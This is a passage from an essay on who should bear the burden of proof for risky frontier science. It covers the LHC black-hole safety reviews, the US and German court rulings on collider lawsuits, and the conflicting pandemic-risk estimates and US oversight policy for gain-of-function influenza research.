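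Johnson also observed that the conclusion was stated more confidently as it moved up through CERN. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever", the safety group wrote of "no conceivable danger", and the policy committee called the group's work "proof". "Proof" was too strong a word for a case that depended on eight stars and an assumption about the lightest black holes. But the 2003 study had already denied any conceivable risk, so the language did not simply get stronger over time. *The Black Hole Case* also wrongly says that Giddings and Mangano never relied on the Sun, when they used it to exclude heavy charged black holes.

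CERN deliberately avoided giving numbers for the risk. After a talk there in August 2008, an audience member complimented John Ellis, a theorist in the safety group, for never using the word "probability", and Ellis replied, "Absolutely." CERN's chief scientific officer, Jos Engelen, told *The New Yorker* that officials had instructions to describe the probability of disaster as zero. They had some reason to be wary, because the public can easily mistake an upper bound for a forecast. But CERN, like Brookhaven before it, never stated a standard of proof.

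In 2010 Ellis told *Physics World* that the safety reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion". Johnson took this as apparent confirmation that the reviewers had worked towards the result they wanted. Ellis had also said that the answer to each new speculation "always comes back to the cosmic-ray argument", and that people had a right to expect CERN to demonstrate that the argument was valid. He seems to have meant that natural cosmic-ray collisions had already shown the collider to be safe, so the reviews could only confirm it. This is a fair defence of the cosmic-ray argument in general, but not of every version of it. The simple version, based on the Earth's survival, failed for neutral black holes, and Giddings and Mangano had to rebuild it using white dwarfs. If they had found no suitable stars, the case against the faster-growing black holes would have depended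 much more on theory.

Other facts count in the physicists' favour. CERN estimates that half the world's particle physicists do research there, so few qualified reviewers had no connection to it. Giddings and Mangano published their calculations in detail, which allowed Plaga to criticise them. Professional bodies in the United States and Britain endorsed the safety report, and a group in Frankfurt also concluded that the black holes were harmless. The change in arguments is not suspicious in itself, because physicists, including Giddings, had drawn attention to the possibility of black holes themselves, and the safety arguments had to address new theories. But the safety group never said what finding would have justified a delay, so its readers could not judge how much the decision depended on the evidence.

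### What years of operation can show

Ellis told his colleagues in August 2008 that the best way to end the argument was to get the LHC working, and that within weeks they would know the safety group had been right. An electrical fault that September damaged 53 of the machine's magnet units before any collisions took place. When CERN restarted the machine the following year, it limited the collision energy to 7 TeV. It later raised the limit to 8 TeV and, in 2015, to 13 TeV. CERN therefore increased the energy in steps, roughly as Plaga had proposed, but for engineering reasons.

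The LHC's years of operation are strong evidence against the fastest scenarios. If a black hole near CERN had released 12 megatons of energy a second, people elsewhere would have noticed and survived the initial explosion to report it. The selection effect that weakens evidence from the Earth's survival therefore doesn't apply to the absence of such an explosion. Otto Rössler, a German chaos theorist, had calculated that the world might end slightly more than five years after the first full-energy collisions. The LHC came close to full energy in 2015, and that period has since passed.

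The same record provides almost no evidence about black holes that grow slowly. In Giddings and Mangano's worst case, a black hole would need at least 300,000 years to consume the Earth, and less than 0.01% of that time has passed since the LHC's first collisions. Neither Ellis's few weeks nor a few decades would be long enough to test this possibility.

The detectors can provide a different kind of evidence, because an evaporating black hole should leave a distinctive burst of particles. Such a burst would support Hawking's prediction and remove much of the worry. Its absence could mean either that the LHC makes no black holes or that it makes some that don't evaporate. The case against slow-growing black holes therefore still depends on the theory and astronomy that CERN relied on in 2008.

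## The collider lawsuits: what courts required of people who warned

While Plaga and CERN's physicists were exchanging papers in 2008, other opponents of the LHC were trying to stop it in court. CERN was hard to sue because it is an intergovernmental organisation whose treaties with Switzerland and France protect it from legal proceedings there. According to *The Black Hole Case*, the Swiss courts dismissed one lawsuit for that reason, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected a request for emergency measures in a short email that gave no reasons. Opponents could still sue the governments that had helped pay for the LHC, and lawsuits in the United States and Germany produced written decisions on what a person who warns of a catastrophe has to show.

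### *Sancho v. Department of Energy*

In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho, without a lawyer, sued CERN and two US agencies in Hawaii. They alleged that the collider could destroy the Earth by making a strangelet, a black hole or a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle they thought might set off a runaway reaction. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires an agency to prepare an environmental impact statement before any "major Federal action" that significantly affects the environment. The same law had delayed the frost-bacteria test in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*. Even a complete victory would only have caused a pause while officials wrote the statement.

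Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) because she found no major federal action. The United States had contributed $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, about 9%, and earlier courts had found shares of 10%, 6% and 1.6% too small. It could attend meetings of CERN's council but had no vote. The plaintiffs, Wagner and Sancho, disputed this at the hearing but offered no written evidence, so Gillmor ruled that they had not met their "burden of production" on whether her court could hear the case. She also rejected their appeal to the European precautionary principle because it had never become part of American law.

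The burden that the plaintiffs failed to meet therefore concerned budgets and voting rights. Gillmor made no finding about whether the collider was safe, although the government had submitted CERN's 2008 safety report and three physicists, including Frank Wilczek, had filed a brief. She accepted that the lawsuit reflected "disagreement among scientists" and that the debate concerned "more than just the physicists", but she thought the debate belonged in the political process. By then, little remained to be decided in the United States, because the American parts were finished and already in Geneva.

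In the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), three appeal judges upheld the dismissal because Wagner lacked standing, the right to bring the case. A plaintiff must show an injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. An injury requires at least "some credible threat of harm", and the judges held that a "speculative fear of future harm" does not qualify. They added that no ruling could stop the collider, because the United States did not control CERN and nobody had properly served CERN with the lawsuit. Mank (2010), in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, notes that the Ninth Circuit had long been more liberal than the federal appeals court in Washington about standing in cases over skipped procedures. Wagner therefore lost in a relatively favourable court, though the decision is not a precedent.

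The points about control and remedy are hard to dispute. The point about injury is more troubling, because the threat's credibility was the very question Wagner wanted a court to examine. The judges decided in a few sentences, without mentioning physics, that the threat was not credible. They also gave no weight to the size of the harm. Under p* = C / H, a one-in-a-million chance of losing the Earth is much worse than a one-in-ten chance of losing a building, but only the second would clearly count as a credible threat.

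The Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), an advocacy group that filed a brief for the physicists, went further and argued that the claim contained "no particularized injury". The destruction of the Earth would harm everyone, and if that were enough to defeat a claim, nobody could sue over the worst possible harms.

American judges have sometimes been much more cautious. *The Black Hole Case* recounts a 1946 case in which a Kentucky railway tried to stop a coal company from removing underground pillars of coal, which might bring a landslide down on its trains. Equal numbers of experts testified on each side. The appeal judges conceded that a disaster was improbable but ruled for the railway, writing that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, this would forbid almost everything. But the case concerned a familiar danger, since everyone knew that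 ground above a mine can sink and that hillsides can slide, whereas Wagner's opponents denied that the danger he warned of existed at all.

### The German order of February 2010

Germany, unlike the United States, was a member of CERN with a vote on its council. A German citizen living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from the collider, feared that the planet might have less than five years left. She wanted Germany to press CERN to keep the collider's energy at the level of older machines until someone had refuted her warning empirically. Two administrative courts turned her down. On 18 February 2010, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up her complaint and explained what she would have needed to show (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010).

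The judges were willing to consider her case early. They noted in paragraph 8 that the collider would reach the energy she feared before the ordinary courts finished, and that if she was right she would then have lost her rights for good.

They also described a strong duty to protect life. They wrote in paragraph 12 that the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state has to act. This resembles p* = C / H but leaves out the cost of acting. An event of "apocalyptic" proportions must be "practically excluded" according to the current state of science and technology. Paragraph 13 adds that the state must take suitable precautions if such a disaster is a comprehensible possibility, meaning one that scientists discuss or at least cannot completely rule out. If the state is itself taking part in the activity, it must refrain. Only doubts that go beyond reason count as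 "residual risk", which everyone in a technological society has to accept.

Those two paragraphs might have won her the case on their own, but paragraphs 15 and 16 require anyone who invokes the duty to first give a coherent account of a danger. Pointing to isolated warnings is not enough. The judges reasoned that without some minimum standard, officials could not tell the warnings they ought to investigate from "irrelevant hypothetical prophecies".

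The complainant did not meet that standard. She had demanded that the state refute her warning, but the judges held that such a demand cannot replace reasons for the warning (paragraph 23). They rejected a general distrust of physics as grounds and required an objector to address the evidence against the claim at an adequate technical level (paragraph 24). She had relied partly on ideas labelled "atto-quasar" and "superfluidity", which by her own account nobody had published or worked out even in outline. The judges warned that people could block any research by making up, for a single experiment, causal stories that nobody can check independently (paragraph 25).

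The size of the alleged harm did not excuse her either, according to paragraph 26. The same court had required strict protection in two earlier decisions on nuclear power. In those cases everyone agreed that radioactivity could kill, and they disputed whether engineers could contain it.

The court rejected a German woman's case mainly because she was "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would ...", as translated in a news report, *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010). The headline exaggerates what the judges had asked of her, which was to explain coherently how the collider could end the world, not to prove that it would.

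### A two-stage rule

The order amounts to a two-stage rule. The objector first bears a modest burden of production and must describe a mechanism for the disaster that is coherent, open to checking and argued with some knowledge of the science. If the objector does so, the state, and in effect the proponent it supports, bears the heavy burden of showing that the disaster is practically excluded. The judges did not use these terms, and they gave no number for "practically excluded". Because the complainant failed at the first stage, they never had to decide how the second would work.

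Plaga's argument is a better test. He published a mechanism with calculations and answered his critics in detail. *The Black Hole Case* reports that journals rejected his paper, and a court might have called it an isolated warning. But CERN's side thought it worth a technical reply, which should be enough to meet a burden of production. Taken literally, paragraph 13 would then have required Germany to insist on precautions. Germany could have done so without asking for the collider to be closed, since Plaga himself had proposed raising its energy gradually.

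In paragraphs 20 and 21, however, the judges gave the government considerable freedom at the second stage. It has to consider every tenable scientific view but does not have to act on each one. A court has no reason to intervene merely because the scientific majority cannot disprove a purely theoretical possibility. The judges described the dissenting scientists as claiming only that nobody had refuted their models, which depended on many uncertain assumptions. That description fits Plaga fairly well, so he would probably have passed the first stage and lost at the second. His best chance would have been to argue that the government had failed to consider a tenable view at all, because CERN had left the objection about light black holes unanswered.

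### Pascal's mugging

Paragraphs 25 and 26 discuss a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. In the thought experiment, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and threatens to use magical powers to cause enormous harm if you refuse. You don't believe the stranger, but you can't be certain the claim is false. The stranger can therefore keep increasing the threatened harm until the expected loss from refusing exceeds the value of the wallet.

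The formula p* = C / H has the same weakness, because an objector can raise H just by claiming a bigger disaster. Suppose a judge gives a stranger's warning about the virus experiment a one-in-a-trillion chance of being right. If the stranger predicts ten million deaths, p* is 1 in 100,000, as before, and the judge's estimate is far below it. If the stranger predicts extinction and counts Kent's 10¹⁷ future people, p* drops to 1 in 10¹⁵. The judge's estimate is now a thousand times the threshold, although the stranger has offered no new evidence.

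More careful cost-benefit analysis does not help a judge much, as Johnson shows for RHIC in *The Black Hole Case*. Richard Posner had assumed a catastrophe risk of 1 in 10 million a year and a cost of extinction of $600 trillion, and calculated that the collider would cost society $100 million more than it was worth. Johnson raised Posner's guess about the scientific benefits by 40%, lowered his $50,000 value for a life by 30%, and got a net gain of $1.1 billion. At the more usual $5 million per life, the loss of everyone alive comes to $30 quadrillion, or nearly $4 × 10²⁴ if future generations are included.

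Objectors who must give a coherent account of how a disaster would happen can't win just by claiming that it would be enormous. Other scientists can check such an account for mistakes, which they can't do with a bare claim about the disaster's size. The same test applies to claims in favor of the collider. Johnson quotes Stephen Hawking calling the LHC "vital if the human race is not to stultify and eventually die out". If high stakes were enough without a mechanism, this remark would be as good a reason to hurry the project as the German complaint was to stop it.

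But the test solves only part of the problem, because an ingenious physicist could probably construct a consistent model in which almost any new machine is dangerous. If the state then had to rule out that model completely, an improbable warning would again be enough to stop a project. Somebody has to judge how likely the model is to be true, and the Bundesverfassungsgericht left that judgment to the government.

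A coherence test can also reject real dangers. A lawsuit about black holes at colliders would have failed it in 1999, two years before theorists proposed a mechanism for producing them. Before the Castle Bravo test, nobody had described the lithium reaction that made the bomb so powerful. But a court can hardly give weight to dangers nobody has described, because anyone could cite them against every new experiment.

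### The reliance on CERN's own experts

The German judges had good reasons to defer. They could not settle a dispute in particle physics, and they feared that experiments would become impossible if any unrefuted theory could stop them. They also thought that the legislature and government should decide how much uncertainty to accept in research. But deference makes sense only if the government has examined the risk, and the complainant said that the government had simply adopted the majority view. The judges replied that this did not violate the constitution, and that the government was entitled to rely on knowledge that science treats as well established.

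In this field much of that knowledge came from CERN, whose report the American government had also used as its evidence of safety. AFP's *German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2012) reports that a German woman lost a further case in the higher administrative court in Münster in October 2012. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* quotes a state justice ministry's account of the ruling, which said CERN's safety reports of 2003 and 2008 showed that a hazard was "impossible" according to the state of science, an even stronger claim than "practically excluded". The 2003 report was also weak support, because its case on black holes had depended entirely on evaporation.

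Outside CERN, *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN* (Lübbert 2008) discussed the black hole question for the German parliament's research service, but the constitutional judges did not cite it. At the second stage, the judges place a heavy burden on the state, yet CERN had chosen the people who produced most of the evidence used to meet that burden.

### Johnson's proposals for judges

Johnson thinks judges could do better without mastering the physics. The usual American rules on expert evidence would not help them much. One factor is whether the relevant scientists generally accept a claim, which is circular when those scientists are accused of misjudging their own experiment. Judges may also have very little time, since a court can hear a request for a temporary halt ten days after the defendant receives notice. In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson therefore suggests that they ask how likely the safety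 assessment is to be wrong.

A judge can find out how new the underlying theory is and how quickly it is changing. The complexity of the argument matters too, because every added assumption or borrowed measurement is another chance for error. Giddings and Mangano, for example, cited observations from a single 2007 paper for five of the eight white dwarfs. The researchers who wrote it had no reason to expect that anyone would use their data to judge whether the Earth was safe.

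Johnson also wants judges to examine the assessors' culture and incentives. Members of a close-knit group may suppress their doubts or talk themselves out of them. In his 2008 talk at CERN, John Ellis invited anyone who thought microscopic black holes would be stable to raise a hand, then reminded the audience that he was holding a laser. A joke is weak evidence of pressure, but a court could ask physicists under oath whether they had felt any. On incentives, Johnson points out that it would be a scandal if a drug company relied on a safety assessment by five of its own employees.

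In his 2017 chapter, Johnson adds that judges could compare what experts say about their own experiment with what they say about other risks. The particle physicist Lisa Randall considered the danger from the LHC negligible, but when writing about the financial crisis, she warned that even unlikely events need attention if their impact could be large, and that experts have conflicts of interest. Randall herself acknowledged the tension between these positions. Such a comparison can only give judges a reason to inquire further, because someone may have good reasons to trust physicists' predictions more than bankers'.

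Johnson partly shares the obvious worry that all this favours objectors. He writes that courts would become "marionettes" of frivolous objectors if they halted every project whose science was too complex to follow. He adds that judges should reject arguments that prove too much, such as the argument that scientists were once wrong about the Sun going around the Earth. But his own criteria could still give a strict judge grounds for stopping many frontier experiments, because most involve new theory, long arguments and reviewers whose careers depend on the field. Johnson's preliminary assessment went against CERN, even though he thought a disaster very unlikely and took no position on whether to stop the collider.

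The formula from Ord and colleagues suggests that evidence of bias or complexity raises the chance that the safety argument is flawed but does not change the chance of disaster if it is, which depends on the objector's mechanism. If a judge learns who wrote a safety report and raises their estimate of the chance of a flaw from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the part of the risk that comes from a flawed argument rises a hundredfold. That increase could matter for a danger with a worked-out mechanism, but for the "atto-quasar" it still leaves a risk that nobody has given any reason to take seriously.

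Johnson's questions are therefore most useful for checking whether the state has met its heavy burden, once an objector has passed the coherence test. A fair judge would also ask the objectors these questions, since they may want attention or have their own theories to promote.

A judge who finds the reviewers too close to a project could ask outsiders to review it instead of forbidding it. The only drawback would be the delay. The LHC produced no collisions for more than a year after its electrical fault, while the American appeal was pending and the German case was moving through the courts. Independent physicists could have spent that year looking for flaws in the safety case without delaying any experiments.

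## Gain-of-function research: risk estimates orders of magnitude apart

In 2014 and 2015, specialists in the dispute over gain-of-function research published probabilities of a laboratory-made influenza pandemic that differ by a factor of about 40 million, although they started from the same accident reports. Workers in laboratories that handle pathogens sometimes catch infections and report them, and this record should have made the dispute easier to settle than the one over colliders. The reviewers at Brookhaven and CERN had no accident record, because no collider had ever produced a dangerous strangelet or black hole.

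Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen in ways that may make it more harmful, more transmissible or able to infect new hosts. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, scientists do it to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines. Most of this work could not start a pandemic. The dispute is about the small part that might create a microbe that is deadly to people and spreads easily among them.

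### Two influenza papers

The bird flu virus H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam each submitted a paper on modified bird flu viruses that could spread between mammals. The editors of *Nature* and *Science* asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, to review the papers. According to *COVID-19 and the gain of function debates*, the board asked the journals to hold them back while it considered whether the details could help someone make a weapon.

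The work was already finished, so the burden of proof applied only to publication. The default was to publish, and *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that withholding the results of publicly funded research after submission had no precedent. Objectors therefore had to persuade the board, which could only advise. The board first recommended leaving out key details, then supported publishing revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012.

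The board also depended on the researchers for its understanding of the danger. Fouchier had publicly described his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". When he later explained that it spread less readily than seasonal flu, Michael Imperiale, a board member, said this was news to him.

In January 2012, Kawaoka, Fouchier and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in research that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* reports that they extended the pause and ended it after a year, saying that some countries had met the conditions for resuming. As with the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, waiting became the default because the researchers agreed to it, but this time the same researchers also decided when to resume.

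### The Cambridge Working Group and Scientists for Science

In July 2014, after accidents with anthrax and influenza at laboratories of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a group of scientists that included the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch issued a statement as the Cambridge Working Group. The statement, quoted in ZNetwork's *an accident waiting to happen*, said that newly created potential pandemic pathogens "raise grave new concerns". The group wanted experiments that create them curtailed until someone had quantitatively assessed the risks and benefits and compared the work with safer approaches. This would put the burden of proof on those who wanted the experiments to proceed and make waiting the default.

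A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied later that month. Its members, who included Fouchier and Kawaoka, were confident that researchers could do the work safely under existing rules. They wanted to make laboratories safer rather than limit the types of experiment. They also argued that comparing risks and benefits in advance is unreliable, because the results of basic research are often unexpected and build up over years. On this view, the burden of proof should fall on anyone who wants to stop an experiment.

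The US government largely sided with the Cambridge group. In October 2014 it stopped new funding for projects reasonably expected to make influenza or the SARS or MERS coronaviruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. It asked researchers with existing grants or private money to pause voluntarily. Surveillance and vaccine development could continue. NIH at first identified about 18 projects that might be affected. The number eventually reached 21, and NIH exempted ten.

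The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, with advice from the biosecurity board and the National Academy of Sciences. A scientist whose project had stopped could apply for an exemption but could not end the pause by producing evidence of safety.

### Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation

Two months into the pause, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) showed what a quantitative assessment might look like in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They multiplied together the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected, the chance that the infection spreads worldwide, and the number of people a pandemic would kill.

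For the first number they used American reports from laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second highest of four containment levels. There had been four infections in at most 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. A computer simulation had put the chance that a worker infected with a transmissible flu would start an uncontrolled outbreak at 10% to 20%, and simpler models gave anything from 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives a yearly chance of causing a pandemic of

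0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, at the low end, and

0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012, or about 1 in 800, at the high end.

Past influenza pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, which was then about seven billion. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the new virus would kill between 1% of those infected, if it had become much milder, and 60%, the rate recorded for H5N1. The death toll would be

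7 billion × 0.24 × 0.01 ≈ 17 million at the low end, and

7 billion × 0.38 × 0.6 ≈ 1.6 billion at the high end.

The expected toll is therefore about 1,700 to 1.9 million deaths per year of this work at one laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby published a range of 2,000 to 1.4 million. They gave the low end of a pandemic's death toll as 2 million, but they probably meant 20 million, because a 1-in-10,000 chance of 2 million deaths would give an expected toll of only 200.

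They repeated the calculation with data from a federal institute whose staff had caught three infections in 634,500 hours of level-3 work. That is about one infection per 100 full-time workers per year, which implies 10,000 to over 10 million expected deaths for each worker-year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons it might be too high or too low. Most of the research took place in laboratories with extra precautions, and a virus that spreads among laboratory animals might not spread among people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels, so the true accident rate at level 3 could be higher. Even for their low figure, they assumed that the virus can cause a pandemic in people, so the risk could be lower still.

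### Fouchier's calculation

Fouchier objected that the calculation applied average accident rates to a laboratory that was far from average. In his reply, also published in *mBio*, he adjusted each number for the precautions taken in Rotterdam (Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, 2015).

He counted workers instead of laboratories. The same reports covered 70,000 person-years, and none of the infections had involved a virus, so he put the rate of viral infection below 1 in 70,000 per person-year. He then divided it by ten for sealed cabinets, training and a rule that staff handle animals in pairs. Vaccination, which he took to be 65% effective, left 35% of the remaining risk, and antiviral drugs left 20% of that. The result was

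1/70,000 × 0.1 × 0.35 × 0.2 ≈ 1 in 10 million per person-year.

With ten people using the facility, he expected less than one infection in a million years.

For onward spread, Fouchier began with Lipsitch and Inglesby's 5% to 60%. He divided it by 100 because vaccinated and treated workers should give off less virus, by another 100 because the laboratory quarantines anyone exposed, and by two because the viruses had adapted to ferrets, the animals used in the studies, and not to people. That left a chance of 2.5 to 30 in a million that an infected worker would infect others. Multiplying the higher figure by the infection rate for ten workers gives

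1 in a million × 30 in a million = 3 × 10⁻¹¹ a year,

or once in 33 billion years. Fouchier called the risk negligible, pointing out that the Earth is only about five billion years old. He also thought the assumed death tolls unrealistic. Lynn Klotz, who had published a similar risk estimate, complained to the biosecurity board in *Detailed response to Fouchier's criticism of my mBio comments* (2015) that Fouchier had never addressed his calculation of possible deaths.

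### Where the factor of 40 million comes from

The table breaks the difference between the two yearly probabilities into its parts. The replies are from Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*.

| Fouchier's change | Lowers the probability by a factor of | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Count only viral infections | 4 | Having seen none does not make the rate low |
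| Count ten workers, not an average laboratory of 34 | 3.4 | Many people with access spend little time inside |
| Sealed cabinets, training, work in pairs | 10 | The precautions help, but the number is arbitrary |
| Vaccination | 2.9 | The accident rate already includes vaccinated workers |
| Antiviral drugs | 5 | An exposure may go unnoticed |
| Infected workers give off less virus | 100 | More likely 5 to 8, and only if treatment is quick |
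| Quarantine | 100 | No data, and someone has to notice the exposure first |
| Virus adapted to ferrets | 2 | This contradicts the reason for doing the research |

The first reply is that a record of 2,044 laboratory-years without a viral infection rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.15%, almost the same as the 0.2% Fouchier wanted to replace. Viral infections had also occurred in high-containment laboratories in other countries, including China, Singapore and Britain.

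Three round numbers in Fouchier's calculation, 10, 100 and 100, account for a factor of 100,000 in the difference between the two estimates. Without them, the estimates would differ by a factor of about 400. Fouchier had reasons for each number. Quarantine, for example, would cut a worker's contacts from about 100 people to one or none. But nobody had measured how well these precautions prevented the spread of a real laboratory infection. Lipsitch and Inglesby would not lower their estimate for such a precaution without evidence for a number, while Fouchier lowered his by the amount he thought reasonable. The two estimates therefore already reflected different views about who bears the burden of proof when an input is unknown.

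Multiplying the factors also assumes that the precautions fail independently. In three accidents at the CDC in 2014, staff moved dangerous material out of a containment laboratory because they mistakenly thought it was harmless. When that happens, sealed cabinets don't help, the people exposed may not be vaccinated, and nobody knows to quarantine them. If one infection in ten happened this way, the precautions against onward spread could reduce the risk by at most a factor of ten, even if they worked perfectly for the other nine. Fouchier estimated that the same precautions reduce the risk by a factor of 10,000, leaving out the adjustment for ferrets.

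This case of argument failure is the strongest reason to doubt his result, because even a 1-in-1,000 chance that the usual precautions do not apply would add far more risk than he calculated. But it does not show that Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure is right for Rotterdam. They accepted that the extra precautions deserved some credit and left impartial assessors to decide how much.

The gap affects whether the research is justified. At $10 million per life, their lowest figure of 1,700 deaths means a laboratory's work would have to be worth $17 billion a year to justify the risk. With Fouchier's highest probability, it would have to be worth only half a million dollars, even using the estimate of 1.6 billion deaths that he rejected. If an arbitrator granted Fouchier only a factor of ten for his facility and five for reduced shedding of virus, the lowest expected toll would drop to 34 deaths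 a year, and the work would have to be worth $340 million. Even this compromise may not settle the matter, because the two sides also disputed the benefits of the work.

### Benefits that safer research could not provide

In the formula p* = C / H, C is what society loses by forbidding an experiment. If the money and scientists can move to other useful work, C is only the difference in value between the experiment and that work. Suppose a programme would produce benefits worth $100 million and a safer programme with the same budget would produce $90 million. C is then $10 million, and the acceptable risk is a tenth of what it would be if the alternative were to do nothing.

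Central to Lipsitch and Inglesby's case was a comparison between a portfolio of influenza research that included the dangerous experiments and one that spent the same money on vaccines, surveillance and safer laboratory studies. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, based the duty to make this comparison on the Nuremberg Code, the postwar rules for experiments on people. The code requires an experiment that puts lives at risk to offer benefits that are large enough to justify the risk and that safer methods cannot provide. It protects research participants, but *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis from 2016, reports that Lipsitch and his co-authors thought its reasoning applied to risky research more generally. People who might catch an escaped virus have a stronger complaint than participants do in one respect,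 since nobody asks for their consent.

The best candidate for a unique benefit was proof that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals through a few mutations. Lipsitch and Inglesby conceded that nobody could have shown this definitively without making such a virus, but they saw no effect on pandemic preparations. Some countries had been stockpiling H5N1 vaccine before the experiments, and governments ought to have planned for the virus in any case. To satisfy them, a proponent would have to show both that only the dangerous experiment can answer a question and that somebody would act differently, and better, because of the answer.

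Proponents said that people were already using the findings. If scientists know which mutations help a virus spread, health agencies can look for them in samples from birds and respond early. CDC staff reported that they had sent teams to Cambodia partly because viruses there carried mutations identified in the ferret studies. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that the information was in use, but that this didn't show it had improved anyone's decisions. The effect of a mutation depends on the rest of the virus's genes, and nobody had ever identified a pandemic strain before its pandemic. The 2009 virus, which killed at least 100,000 people, lacked one of the mutations on the watch list, so surveillance based on that list might have rated it less dangerous than it was.

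They also noticed that one of Fouchier's arguments for safety weakened his case for the benefits. If viruses adapted to ferrets are usually harmless to people, an escape is less dangerous, but the mutations are also a poor guide to which natural viruses threaten people. If a quarter of the modified strains would spread well and be highly lethal in people, the risk falls to a quarter of the original estimate, which is still very large, and three out of four warnings based on the research would be false alarms.

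In 2015, Buhnerkempe, Gostic and colleagues tested whether influenza transmission in ferrets predicts transmission in people by comparing 240 estimates from the two species. Transmission in ferrets accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in human transmission between subtypes of the virus, but the samples were too small to classify an individual strain with confidence. The result supports Fouchier's claim that ferret studies are useful, and also makes it harder to discount the danger of a virus that spreads among ferrets.

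Fouchier's other argument for the research was that influenza pandemics have occurred naturally about every 30 years. If a natural pandemic killed 17 million people, the average toll would be about 560,000 a year, and research that reduced it by 0.3% would save as many lives as the research put at risk by Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate. But the dangerous experiments would have to provide that 0.3% on top of what safer research could achieve with the same money, and nobody had shown that they did.

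Scientists for Science thought it unfair to demand such proof in advance, because many benefits of basic research are unforeseen. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that safer research has unforeseen benefits too. That is a good answer to the general argument, which gives no reason to expect more unforeseen benefits from the dangerous work. But scientists can describe an experiment's dangers beforehand more easily than they can describe what they will learn, so requiring them to prove unique benefits in advance will stop some experiments that would have been worth doing.

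### The Gryphon study and the 2017 framework

During the pause, NIH commissioned the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to study the risks and benefits. The final report, published in 2016, estimated relative risk by comparing modified viruses with natural strains that laboratories already handled. Gryphon's analysts judged the data on human error and laboratory infections too poor to support a reliable absolute probability, so the report did not choose between the two calculations in *mBio*.

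Gryphon's estimates of relative risk helped to show which experiments deserved the most attention. The analysts found that many kinds of modification would add little to the danger of a pandemic and that a few could add a great deal. But relative risk alone cannot show how likely an experiment is to cause a disaster, or whether that risk is acceptable. If a modified virus is ten times as dangerous as the natural strain, and the risk from the natural strain might be either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a billion, the new risk could be above or below almost any threshold. Gryphon also assessed the benefits in words rather than numbers, so nobody could subtract the risks from them.

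The biosecurity board drew on the study for its advice in May 2016. It concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight and proposed principles for deciding what to fund. Under one of them, which adopted the Cambridge group's argument, research would be funded only if no less risky method could answer the same scientific question equally well. The board set no numerical limit on risk.

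In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, adopted most of this in a framework and lifted the pause. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* says the framework applied to pathogens likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause significant illness or death. It covered viruses that researchers had enhanced and excluded those found in nature. An applicant had to persuade a departmental committee that the benefits justified the risks and that no safer method would do as well. Research could go ahead once the committee and the funding agency were satisfied.

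Only three projects are known to have reached the committee in its first five years. Few scientists may have wanted to do such work, or the funding agency, which chose the projects to refer to the committee, may have read the definition narrowly. A heavy burden of persuasion has little effect if someone with an interest in the research decides when it applies.

Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right, because the department did not publish the committee's reasoning. Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020), in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, asked the government to publish each review before the work began and to require a senior official to approve it. The framework had put the burden of proof where they wanted it, so their main doubt was now whether anyone could check that applicants had met it.

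### From review to prohibition

The COVID-19 pandemic revived the dispute because some people suspected that the virus came from a laboratory, while others thought the evidence pointed to animals. In May 2024 the government issued a broader policy that combined the 2017 framework with older rules on research that others could misuse. In its notice to institutions, NIH described two categories, the second of which covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential and again required departmental review. Scientists and their institutions had to identify such work themselves, which reduced dependence on the funding agency.

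The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for its replacement. In its notice under the order, quoted by the University of Maine, NIH said it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend all other such work at least until the new policy was in place. As in 2014, the default was to wait, and a researcher could not end the suspension by showing that an experiment was safe.

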